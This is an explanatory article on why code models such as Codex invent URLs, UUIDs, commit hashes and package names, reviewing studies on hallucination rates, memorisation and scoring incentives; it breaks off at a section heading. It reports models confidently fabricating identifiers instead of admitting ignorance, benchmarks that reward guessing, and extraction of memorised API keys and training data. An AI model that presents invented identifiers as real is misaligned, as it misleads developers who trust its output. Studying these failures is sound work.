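# Why Codex and other code-writing models invent URLs, UUIDs and hashes, and how to guard against it

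## What are these identifiers, and what is Codex?

An identifier is a string that software uses to refer to one particular web page, file, database record or saved version of a program. Code is full of identifiers, so language models that write code produce them all the time. Sometimes a model invents one, meaning that it writes a string with the correct form but no source, and the string refers to nothing or to something other than what the user asked for.

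In a hypothetical example, a developer writing an installation script asks a model for the download address of version 2.4.1 of a small parsing library and the file's SHA-256 checksum, a fingerprint that lets the script confirm the download arrived intact. The developer also asks for the UUID under which the company's test database stores a customer called Harbour Books. The model, which has no access to the web or the database, replies with an address ending in `/download/v2.4.1/parser-2.4.1-linux.tar.gz`, a checksum of exactly 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), and the UUID `3f8a1c52-7b0e-4d96-a1f4-6c2e9b8d0357`. All three look right, but the address returns an error because the library's maintainers label their releases `2.4.1`, without the "v". The checksum does not match the file, and no customer in the database has that UUID.

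A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a piece of text that is often a few characters long. The model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every token it could write next. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) describe this loop for the first Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. At each step they drew from only the most likely tokens, the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 95%. They stopped when the model began something new, such as a line starting with `def`, because it would otherwise have gone on to write more functions.

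A checksum comes out of the same loop as a comment or a variable name. Unless the prompt already holds the string, or a tool supplies it, there is no step in the loop at which anything fetches the page or queries the database. (Where the boundaries between tokens fall inside a long string also matters.)

### The two meanings of Codex

In 2021, "Codex" meant a family of models. Chen and colleagues took models from the GPT-3 family, with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and trained them further on Python code from GitHub, the largest host of public code. They collected the code in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories and filtered out files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, which left 159 GB. To their surprise, starting from GPT-3 did not make the finished model better, though training converged faster.

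HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems written to test Codex, runs each answer against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. The problems test algorithms, simple mathematics and understanding of instructions, so the score is very little help in judging whether a URL the model writes will work. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, the assistant that suggests code as a programmer types.

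Since May 2025, Codex has been the name of a coding agent, a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and, in some settings, search the web. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) introduced it with a model called codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks. Each task ran in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment in OpenAI's cloud that held the user's code. The container lost internet access once setup was complete and the model took over. The agent could calculate the checksum of any file in the container and search the user's code for a UUID, but it could not request a URL to see what came back.

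OpenAI loosened this restriction within months. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 2025) covers GPT-5-Codex, the successor to codex-1. GPT-5-Codex ran both in the cloud and on the user's own computer, where it worked in the terminal or a code editor and could search the web. In the cloud, network access was still off by default, but users could now turn it on for individual projects, either for a list of approved sites or for the whole internet.

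As of December 2026, the newest models in Codex are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Both became available in Codex on November 17 to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Users who run Codex on their own machines can also point it at any model, from any provider, that supports a compatible interface, according to OpenAI's *Codex Models*, a documentation page from the time when GPT-5.5 was the recommended choice. GitHub Copilot, which the 2021 Codex once powered, now offers Astra and Sol too, as GitHub announced in *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026).

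So a finding about "Codex" means little unless you know which model it was and whether it could reach the network. For example, a 2026 agent with web search can look up a download link that a 2021 model would have to complete from memory.

### Guessable, random and computed strings

What a model would need in order to get an identifier right depends on how that identifier came into being.

A URL, or web address, is made mostly of meaningful parts. It gives the name of a site, then a path whose words usually describe the page. A repository slug, the owner/name pair that identifies a project on GitHub, is also made of meaningful words. For example, the slug for the Codex agent's public code is `openai/codex`. People tend to follow conventions when they choose these words, so a model that has learned the conventions can sometimes guess an address it has never seen.

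A model's guess can also be only slightly wrong. Chen and colleagues published their HumanEval problems under the slug `openai/human-eval`, and somebody who knew both the owner and the dataset's name would still have to guess the hyphen. GitHub and OpenAI both announced GPT-6.2, but they formed the addresses of their pages differently. GitHub's consists of the date followed by every word of the title, including "and". OpenAI titled its page "Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol", but the address ends in `introducing-gpt-6-2-astra-sol`, without the "and". Building an address from the title therefore works for GitHub's page but gives a plausible, wrong address for OpenAI's.

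A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a 128-bit number that programmers write as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. The preview image for OpenAI's announcement has one in its address: `e193aefe-5e58-431c-8cd2-adadac0c1496`. The 4 at the start of the third group marks it as version 4, the common kind, and in every version 4 UUID the fourth group begins with 8, 9, a or b. Those two conventions fix 6 of the 128 bits, and a random number generator chooses the other 122, so the digits can't be worked out from the image or customer's name they're attached to. A model can therefore get an existing version 4 UUID right only by copying it from the prompt or a tool's output, or by recall, meaning that it produces the string from what training left in its weights. (Some other versions have more structure. Version 7 begins with a timestamp, and version 5 is calculated from a name, so anyone with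 the right inputs can work out a version 5 UUID.) When a URL contains a UUID, as the image's does, a model may be able to guess most of the address but not the UUID, which is the part that matters.

A hash is a fixed-length string that a program computes from the content of a file or message. The same content always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. Programmers call a hash a checksum when they use it to verify a file.

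Coding agents encounter commit hashes more often than any other kind of hash. Git, which most programmers use to track changes, gives every saved state of a project (a commit) a hash, usually of 40 hexadecimal digits. Git computes it from the files, the preceding commit, the author, the date and the message, so even the author does not know the hash until the commit exists. For example, sayan-oai, a contributor to the Codex repository, proposed carrying commit `d26a9bf671b1c03aabfc32e1092d137c1feb3962` over to an older release line in *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*. Readers can tell from the title roughly what the change does, but they could not work out the hash from it.

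A model that has a file's content and a tool can compute the file's hash by running a one-line command. Without the content, it has to copy the hash or recall it. Recall may work for a few famous hashes. For example, the SHA-256 hash of an empty file, which starts `e3b0c442`, is so common in public code and logs that a model may well reproduce it in full. A model can't be expected to recall the checksum of a small library's release from last week.

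### The odds of hitting something by accident

If a scheme allows M possible strings and N of them are in use, an invented string has about an N/M chance of matching a real identifier.

| Identifier | In use | Chance of an accidental match |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 UUID | 1 billion records | 10^9 / 2^122, about 2 in 10^28 |
| Full commit hash, 40 digits | 100,000 commits | 10^5 / 16^40, about 7 in 10^44 |
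| First 10 digits of a commit hash | 100,000 commits | 10^5 / 16^10, about 1 in 11 million |
| First 7 digits of a commit hash | 100,000 commits | 10^5 / 16^7, about 1 in 2,700 |
| Issue or pull request number below 33,972 in `openai/codex` | nearly all of them | close to 1 |

The division in the first row holds even though a language model's output is far from uniformly random. The records' UUIDs are random, so any string produced independently of them has the same tiny chance of matching one of the billion. The calculation fails if the string is connected to the records, for instance because the UUID appeared in the training data and the model recalled it. In practice, when a model writes a full UUID or a full commit hash that exists, it got the string from an existing source rather than by chance.

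Shortened hashes are easier to match by chance. Programmers often cut a commit hash to about 7 digits, and Git accepts the short form wherever it is unambiguous. A single developer would rarely see a match that occurs once in 2,700 tries, but agents that write commit references all day could easily produce one. Each further digit divides the chance by 16, and Git by default prints longer abbreviations in larger repositories to avoid clashes.

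The last row is the extreme case. GitHub numbers the issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes) of a repository in one running sequence, and sayan-oai's proposal is number 33,972. Almost any lower number a model might invent will belong to a real discussion in that repository, but not the one the user asked about. A program can catch an invented UUID by looking it up, but an invented issue number opens a real page, so somebody has to read the page to notice the mistake.

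This arithmetic does not apply to URLs, because people choose the real ones and the model has learned from people's choices. How often a guessed URL exists has to be measured.

### Placeholders, dead links and new UUIDs

Several things resemble invented identifiers and should stay apart from them, particularly in any count of how often models invent.

A placeholder is a stand-in that the reader is supposed to replace. A common example is `YOUR_API_KEY`, which marks where a programmer must paste the secret string that unlocks a service. The domain `example.com` does a similar job for web addresses; the bodies that run the internet's naming system reserve it for documentation. Using either one doesn't imply that the string refers to the user's own account or site. A realistic sample value, such as a random-looking UUID in a code example with no comment beside it, is harder to classify. The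 model may have produced it as filler, much as a textbook author would, but the developer can't tell, and if the request was for a particular record, the effect is the same as invention.

A dead link is a URL that once worked but whose page has since moved or disappeared. Requesting it returns the same error as requesting an address that never existed. The training data for the 2021 Codex dates from May 2020, so a URL reproduced exactly from that data would still be dead if the page had moved after that date. A test that only counts non-resolving URLs, meaning those that return an error or cannot be reached, does not distinguish these outdated links from invented ones, but an archived copy of the page can show that it once existed. The test also misses an invented URL that happens to open some other page.

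A developer may also ask for a new UUID to label a record that does not exist yet. There is no existing record to misidentify, so the UUID only needs to be well formed and different from every other UUID in use. A random number generator produces such UUIDs reliably, but a language model is a poorer source of randomness.

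## How often do models invent identifiers?

Researchers have studied in some detail how often models invent URLs and package names, but they have hardly measured invented UUIDs and hashes. The oldest evidence is a handful of anecdotes from 2021, when GitHub Copilot ran on the first Codex.

### Early reports, 2021 to 2024

Sam Nguyen, an engineer at the email company SendGrid, asked Copilot for secret API keys and received a list of them. According to Analytics Drift, a technology news site, GitHub's chief executive at the time, Nat Friedman, replied that "these secrets are almost entirely fictional, synthesized from the training data." But the blog post *GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021) quotes another developer, Linus Groh, who got an Airbnb link containing a key that still worked, but stopped working when he changed it. Copilot had probably recalled that key, because a model is very unlikely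 to guess a working one.

"Almost entirely" isn't a measurement, though. GitHub (2021) had searched 453,780 Python suggestions from an internal trial with nearly 300 employees for passages that Copilot quoted from code it had seen before. The resulting rate is for copying, which is a different failure from invention.

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), researchers used 900 prompts to draw secrets out of Copilot and counted the key-like strings it produced. GitGuardian's *Yes, GitHub Copilot can leak secrets* reports that they extracted 2,702 "valid" secrets from 8,127 suggestions, or 33%. A string counted as "valid" if it had the properties of a real key. The researchers tested only some of the strings on live services, so the 33% mixes recalled keys with invented ones in unknown proportions. GitHub describes a filter that cuts off Copilot responses containing hard-coded credentials,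 IP addresses or GitHub URLs.

In October 2024 a blogger asked Copilot how to switch it off, and it gave the address of a page in GitHub's own documentation that returned a 404 ("not found") error. The resulting post, *GitHub's Copilot lies about its own documentation* (2024), calls the address made up, but a page that GitHub had moved could also return a 404.

In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) ran an early test of the URLs that models write when they have no source to copy from. They put 1,715 prompts to seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3 variants to GPT-4, asking each time for details and sources. The answers contained 2,445 different URLs, and bad URLs substantially outnumbered good ones for every model.

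Feldman and colleagues counted a URL as bad if its page took more than two seconds to load or had once existed but was now gone, so the share of invented URLs must have been lower than the share of bad ones. They also tried to check references without URLs, such as article titles. Most were too vague to check, but of the rest, GPT-4 got 17 right and 13 wrong, and GPT-3.5 got 8 right and 8 wrong. They suggest that models do better on these than on URLs because words have stronger statistical ties to one another than the arbitrary characters in many URLs do.

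### URLs from models that can search

Web search should help, since a model can copy an address from its results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests whether it does, using answers that ten models and agents had already given to DRBench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The paper classes all ten as having web search. The researchers requested the URLs in those answers and looked up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted a failed URL as stale (a dead link) if the archive had a copy from any date, and as invented ("hallucinated" in the paper) if it had none.

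| Model or agent | URLs | Non-resolving | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
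| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

The paper's main finding, that models invent 3 to 13% of the URLs they cite and that 5 to 18% do not resolve, is based on these figures. The paper gives the sample size as 53,090 URLs, but the counts for the ten models add up to 23,269. The larger number may include URLs from some of the 13 other DRBench systems that Rao and colleagues excluded. They excluded three of those systems because every URL appeared to be invented.

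Deep research agents search and read over many steps before they write a long report. The two in the study invented 10.7% of their URLs overall, against 4.8% for the eight models that search once and answer. The agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of their URLs. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler models, so the extra steps should not be blamed for the difference.

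Four OpenAI models had no stale URLs, because the Wayback Machine had no copy of any of their links that failed. Rao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were writing addresses without drawing on search results, since a real search index always contains some pages that have since disappeared. This is plausible, but the four models produced only about 110 failed URLs in total. The same pattern could also appear if a product adds tracking tags to the ends of its URLs, because an archive lookup can miss a page when the archived address lacks the tag.

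The study's second sample is much larger, with 168,021 URLs from three models' responses to ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Two of the models are newer than any in the first sample. Rao and colleagues collected these URLs from the parts of each provider's response that record search results and sources, rather than from the text the model wrote, so failures mainly reflect dead links in search indexes. The paper reports only non-resolving rates for this sample: 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates depend on judgement calls. GPT-5.1's sources included 15,273 Reddit pages, which Reddit's servers often blocked an automated checker from viewing. Rao and colleagues counted them all as live after spot checks; counting them all as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's rate to 26.7%.

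So the 3 to 13% comes from the DRBench answers alone, and from models that companies have since replaced.

### Is 3 to 13% a lower bound?

Several of the errors that Rao and colleagues describe push their estimated rates of invention up, so their paper doesn't support calling these rates conservative lower bounds.

The method's most obvious flaw is that it counts a real URL as invented if the page went offline before the Wayback Machine saved it. The archive has never visited much of the web. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote but still calls its result a lower bound.

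The checker also counted some working pages as broken. The main analysis classified a URL as non-resolving if it returned a "too many requests" reply or a connection error. Rao and colleagues later opened a sample of problem URLs from ExpertQA in a real browser and found that 99% of the "too many requests" cases and 52% of the connection errors led to working sites. Any such page without an archived copy would have counted as invented. It is unclear how often this happened in the DRBench answers.

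Other errors push the estimate down. The method counts a URL as valid if the server returns any page, so it misses invented addresses that open the wrong page or show a "not found" message while reporting success. It also doesn't count 403 ("forbidden") errors as failures, which publishers often send to automated visitors. The paper argues that nearly all of these pages are live, but for most of them the browser also met a paywall or a bot check. A site that blocks all automated visitors may return the same error for an address that never existed.

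With errors in both directions and no measure of their sizes, 3 to 13% is better read as a rough estimate. (Rao and colleagues also let models check their own links, which brought the non-resolving share below 1%.)

### URLs in code

A citation in a research report also differs from an address in an install command, and the figures for code are less complete. *Secure or Suspect* (2025) examined language models' install commands for packages in Go, a programming language whose packages are often named by their GitHub address. The models invented more than half of the github.com URLs. They were usually right that the package was on GitHub but made up the repository.

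Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models. The models invented packages, domains and GitHub accounts in all five programming languages studied, and invented more when the prompt explicitly asked for a recommendation. They did worst on plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, where most of the plugins they recommended did not exist.

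Models also make far more errors with newer repositories. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that six models got the slug wrong 0.9% of the time for repositories from before 2019 and 92.4% of the time for those from 2025.

### Package names

Of the identifiers similar to URLs, UUIDs and hashes, package names have the best data on how often models invent them. A package is reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Package names consist of meaningful words, like repository slugs, and a registry lookup immediately shows whether one exists.

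Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Half of their prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands in the answers and by asking each model which packages its code needed and which would suit the task. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the package registries. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

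Spracklen and colleagues then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Many invented names therefore recur reliably when the same model gets the same prompt, so asking again won't get rid of them. Different models mostly invented different names, with 81% of the names produced by only one model.

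The newest figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five models on the same two sets of prompts in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, the models invented between 3.6% (Haiku) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they mentioned. The five models had 104 invented names in common, and just over half of those were a single character away from a real package.

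Counting answers instead of package names changes how the models rank. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained an invented package, depending on the model. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

Churilov concludes that the leading models of 2026 perform about as well as the best commercial models did in 2024, and that the open model no longer lags behind. The second conclusion depends on one open model. The comparison with 2024 is inexact because Churilov extracted names from install and import statements without asking the models for lists, and because some of the prompts may have entered the newer models' training data after Spracklen and colleagues published them. The study also did not test agents that could look up names, and the GPT-6.2 models now in Codex came out months after the test.

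The way a study counts inventions can change these rates as much as the choice of model. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 4.6 to 6.1%, mainly because they counted some correct import statements as inventions. Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one on PyPI, and a simple list comparison treats that as an error. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some very small, but 32.3% if built-in modules counted as missing packages.

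The rate depends even more on the question. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with prompts about things that do not exist, where the right response was to point out the problem. When the prompt involved a nonexistent npm package, the models treated it as real 94% of the time, and the largest ones still did so 87% of the time. With a misspelled version of a real package name, the rate was 14%. For a developer who asks ordinary questions about popular tools, the rate is closer to the 4 or 5% that Churilov measured, but it could be closer to 94% for one who has misremembered a plausible name.

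### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have counted how often models invent UUIDs, commit hashes, checksums or cloud image IDs (which identify the disk image a new server starts from on a provider such as Amazon), though a few have measured something similar.

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) tested whether hashes from the training data of BLOOM-176B, an open model trained mostly on public data, were more predictable to the model than random hexadecimal strings. One hash that occurred only 12 times stood out very clearly from the random strings. This shows that a model can retain traces of a hash after few repetitions, but not whether it could write out the whole hash on request or how often it would write a false one.

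Li and Gao's work on GitHub Actions comes close to covering invented commit hashes, since a plugin reference consists of a slug and a version, which can be a commit hash. They report that models invented both plugins and versions, but their summary of the results doesn't separate hashes from ordinary version labels.

Tests of Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from a written description, would probably be the best place to look for invented cloud image IDs. In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) analysed errors across 458 Terraform tasks and found that models without extra documentation succeeded on only 27.1%. But they used an emulator of Amazon's cloud running on their own machines, so the test is a poor guide to whether an image ID exists at Amazon.

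Rao and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Mugaanyi and colleagues that checked DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly publications, in citations written by chatbots. In the natural sciences 70.9% of the DOIs were valid, against 38.3% in the humanities. (The summary also gives a rate of 89.4% for invented DOIs in the humanities. The two humanities figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same total.) Another study they cite, on medical reviews, found that even when a model named a real paper, the DOI was right only 16 to 20% of the time. These results concern chatbots' reference lists, so they are weak evidence about code.

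The missing figure is how often a model writes a UUID that it has no source for and doesn't remember, instead of leaving a placeholder, running a lookup or saying that it doesn't know. The URL rates can't replace it, because a figure like 5% reflects a mixture of copying, recall and good guesses, and a model can't successfully guess a version 4 UUID.

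## Why does a model invent an identifier instead of saying it does not know?

A model's training data contains far more examples of an identifier's format than of any particular value. When the model hasn't learned the value, it can still generate a string in the right format, and its training does little to teach it to say that the value is missing.

### Learning the form

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable, without checking whether the text is true.

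Public code and logs contain many UUIDs. The hyphens and the version digit are always in the same places, so a model learns to predict them almost perfectly. It can't predict the random digits of a UUID it has never seen, so training pushes it towards giving each of the 16 possible values a probability of about 1/16. It also learns that an admission of ignorance almost never follows `customer_id = "`. When the software around the model picks digits according to these probabilities, it gets a string with hyphens in the right places and random-looking digits between them, and it would get the same kind of string from a better predictor trained on the same data.

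When the model does not know a URL, it can make a sensible guess that is still wrong. The `v2.4.1` in the parsing library's invented URL follows a convention that many projects use but this library does not.

### Recalling the value

Sometimes a model has memorised the real identifier. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They inspected 1,800 that looked likely to contain memorised text and, with OpenAI's help in searching the training data, confirmed that 604 did. Among these were 50 working URLs and 35 passages with UUIDs or similar random-looking strings. One UUID, `1e4bd2a8-e8c8-4a62-adcd-40a936480059`, appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 had also memorised some Git commit hashes.

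Carlini and colleagues counted the copies of nine random strings that each came from a single document, and each string appeared 10 to 311 times in its document. So their results don't show that a model memorizes a UUID after seeing it once.

The researchers also tested how much repetition GPT-2 needed. One training document listed Reddit addresses, each with a random six-character code, and repeated some far more than others. They gave GPT-2 the beginning of such an address and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every address that occurred at least 33 times, but none of the listed examples that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version produced none of the addresses. Today's models are much larger, so they probably need fewer repetitions.

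Each extra copy of a string in the training data moves the model's prediction for the next digit further from 1/16 and closer to certainty. It has to get very close, because one wrong digit spoils the whole string. If we treat each digit of a SHA-256 hash as a separate prediction, a model that gives every correct digit a probability of 90% will write all 64 correctly about once in 850 attempts. At 99% it succeeds about half the time, and at 99.9% about 94% of the time. A half-remembered hash can therefore start correctly and continue with invented digits. The much-repeated hash of an empty file is less likely to go wrong in this way. (Repetition may also help to explain why models get the slugs of old repositories right much more often than those of new ones.)

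Recall also depends on the prompt. After "3.14159", GPT-2 continued with 25 correct digits of pi, but after "pi is 3.14159" it gave 799. Carlini and colleagues found many memorised passages by prompting GPT-2 with a few words from a web page. The same few words did not reliably produce the passage again, but the full text before it nearly always did. A developer who asks for a UUID in a plain question may get an invented one even though the model could have completed the original file correctly.

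Later training as a chatbot doesn't erase this memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries, and some of the passages contained UUIDs.

### Why some errors are unavoidable after pretraining

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often a pretrained model makes false statements about arbitrary facts, which are facts that can't be worked out from any rule or pattern. The limit applies to the extent that the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match real frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a group of statements a total probability of 30%, they make up about 30% of new text of that kind.

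In its simplest form, the result holds with at least 99% probability over possible sets of training data:

false statements ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

n is the number of statements in the training data, and the one-off share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true facts, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods.

Suppose the training data contains a million statements that each link a database record to its UUID. In 300,000 of them, or 30%, the link appears nowhere else in the data. By a statistical estimate that Alan Turing devised, about 30% of further statements of this kind would contain links that are not in the training data.

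A model that only repeated links it had seen would give them 100% of the probability, although they make up only 70% of new statements, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to put roughly 30% on unseen links. It can't tell the few true ones from the astronomical number of false ones, so nearly all of that 30% goes to falsehoods. If the model's miscalibration is 5 percentage points, the limit is 30 − 5 − 0.7, or 24.3%. (The 300F/H term is practically zero for UUIDs.)

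The proof assumes an idealised, unchanging world where all training statements are true, each document contains at most one of these facts, and documents are sampled independently. It also assumes that false possibilities far outnumber true ones and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others. UUIDs fit these last two assumptions unusually well, but URLs fit them less well because they follow conventions.

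Also, the 24.3% describes text that the model generates without a prompt, so it is not an estimate of how often a developer will get a wrong answer. If a developer asks about a record that is missing from the training data, practically any UUID the model gives will be wrong.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". It compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A calibrated model's error rate in writing answers is at least about twice its error rate in judging them. Without a source, a model can only guess whether a UUID is a record's real one or a random one, so it would judge wrongly half the time. A calibrated model that always gave a UUID would therefore be wrong nearly all the time.

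In this version, admissions of ignorance in the training data lower the one-off share, because they add to the total without counting as facts. Code contains few such admissions, so they can't lower its one-off share much.

The theorem doesn't cover every invented identifier. Kalai and Vempala point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if the fact tends to appear more than once in training. The address of a popular library's home page appears in many documents, so when a model invents a different one, the error must have another cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

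The theorem also doesn't make invention inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never invents anything if it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to all others. The limit doesn't apply because such a program isn't calibrated.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the connection by deliberately making calibration worse. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times to make a small model overconfident about them. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that this kind of repetition cut false statements by up to 40%.

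### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be useful and truthful, and they could teach it then to say when it doesn't know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's standard tests work against this, because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Companies choose training methods and models partly by these scores, so they tend to favor models that guess.

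"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests subtract t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer and state the value of t in advance. A right answer earns one point, and "I don't know" still scores zero. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. To maximize its expected score, a model should therefore answer only when it is more than t confident. The table applies this rule to a guessed URL that has a 60% chance of being right.

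| Stated threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | guess |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | guess |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which gives a model real software problems and counts how many of its fixes pass the tests. A model that stops because it lacks a commit hash scores zero on that problem, the same as a model that makes up the hash and fails.

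*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of the argument, adds an experiment with four leading models, including GPT-5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also reduced right answers, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have rejected the change.

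*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and a program rewards the good ones. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, models often become worse calibrated and give more wrong answers in other subject areas. Damani and colleagues also had models state their confidence and rewarded them for stating it accurately. This improved both accuracy and calibration.

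The argument is weaker for UUIDs than for URLs, because a guessed URL is sometimes right and a guessed UUID practically never is. A test that doesn't penalise errors therefore rewards guessing URLs, but it could encourage guessing UUIDs only indirectly, if a model that learns to answer whenever it is unsure does so even when guessing is hopeless. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test it on identifiers.

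Kalai and colleagues argue that web search won't solve the problem, because a search sometimes finds nothing and a model then still gains by guessing.

It is also doubtful whether models can follow the proposed scoring rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, put trivia questions to 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they declined to answer 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 with that line in place barely changed it. The models also declined many questions they could have answered, since they got 35 to 61% right when Moon made them answer everything.

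Larger models do somewhat better. According to Moon, the four leading models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. This result is consistent with the claim that current tests encourage guessing, but it suggests that stating a penalty in the prompt won't be enough to stop the guessing, at least until developers train models to act on the penalty.

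### Signals that the model doesn't know

To admit ignorance reliably, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. There is good evidence that models have such signals, at least for well-known kinds of names.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. In a model that had not yet been trained for chat, they found patterns that indicated whether it recognised the name of, for example, an athlete or a film. When they altered these patterns in the chat version, they changed whether it refused to answer. They therefore suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

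In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated why models with such signals still answer. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the model wrote its first token, they compared its score for the most likely token to begin an answer with its score for the most likely token to begin something like "I don't know". Given one question of each kind, the difference between these scores would correctly identify the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models had useful information about whether they could answer. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions, the score for answering was still at least as high as the score for "I don't know".

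The researchers traced this decision to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those they examined. Components in earlier layers built up a push towards answering, and others in later layers pushed towards declining, but often too weakly to reverse it. A small program that read the activity of these components made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. So some of the failures on these questions came from the model not using information it had.

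Neither study tested UUIDs, hashes or URLs. A famous athlete's name appears in thousands of documents, so a model has many chances to learn to recognise it. It's much less clear that a model could tell whether it has seen a particular company's customer record. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the decision at the start of an answer, while a missing identifier may come up 200 lines into a program.

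### Code leaves a blank to fill

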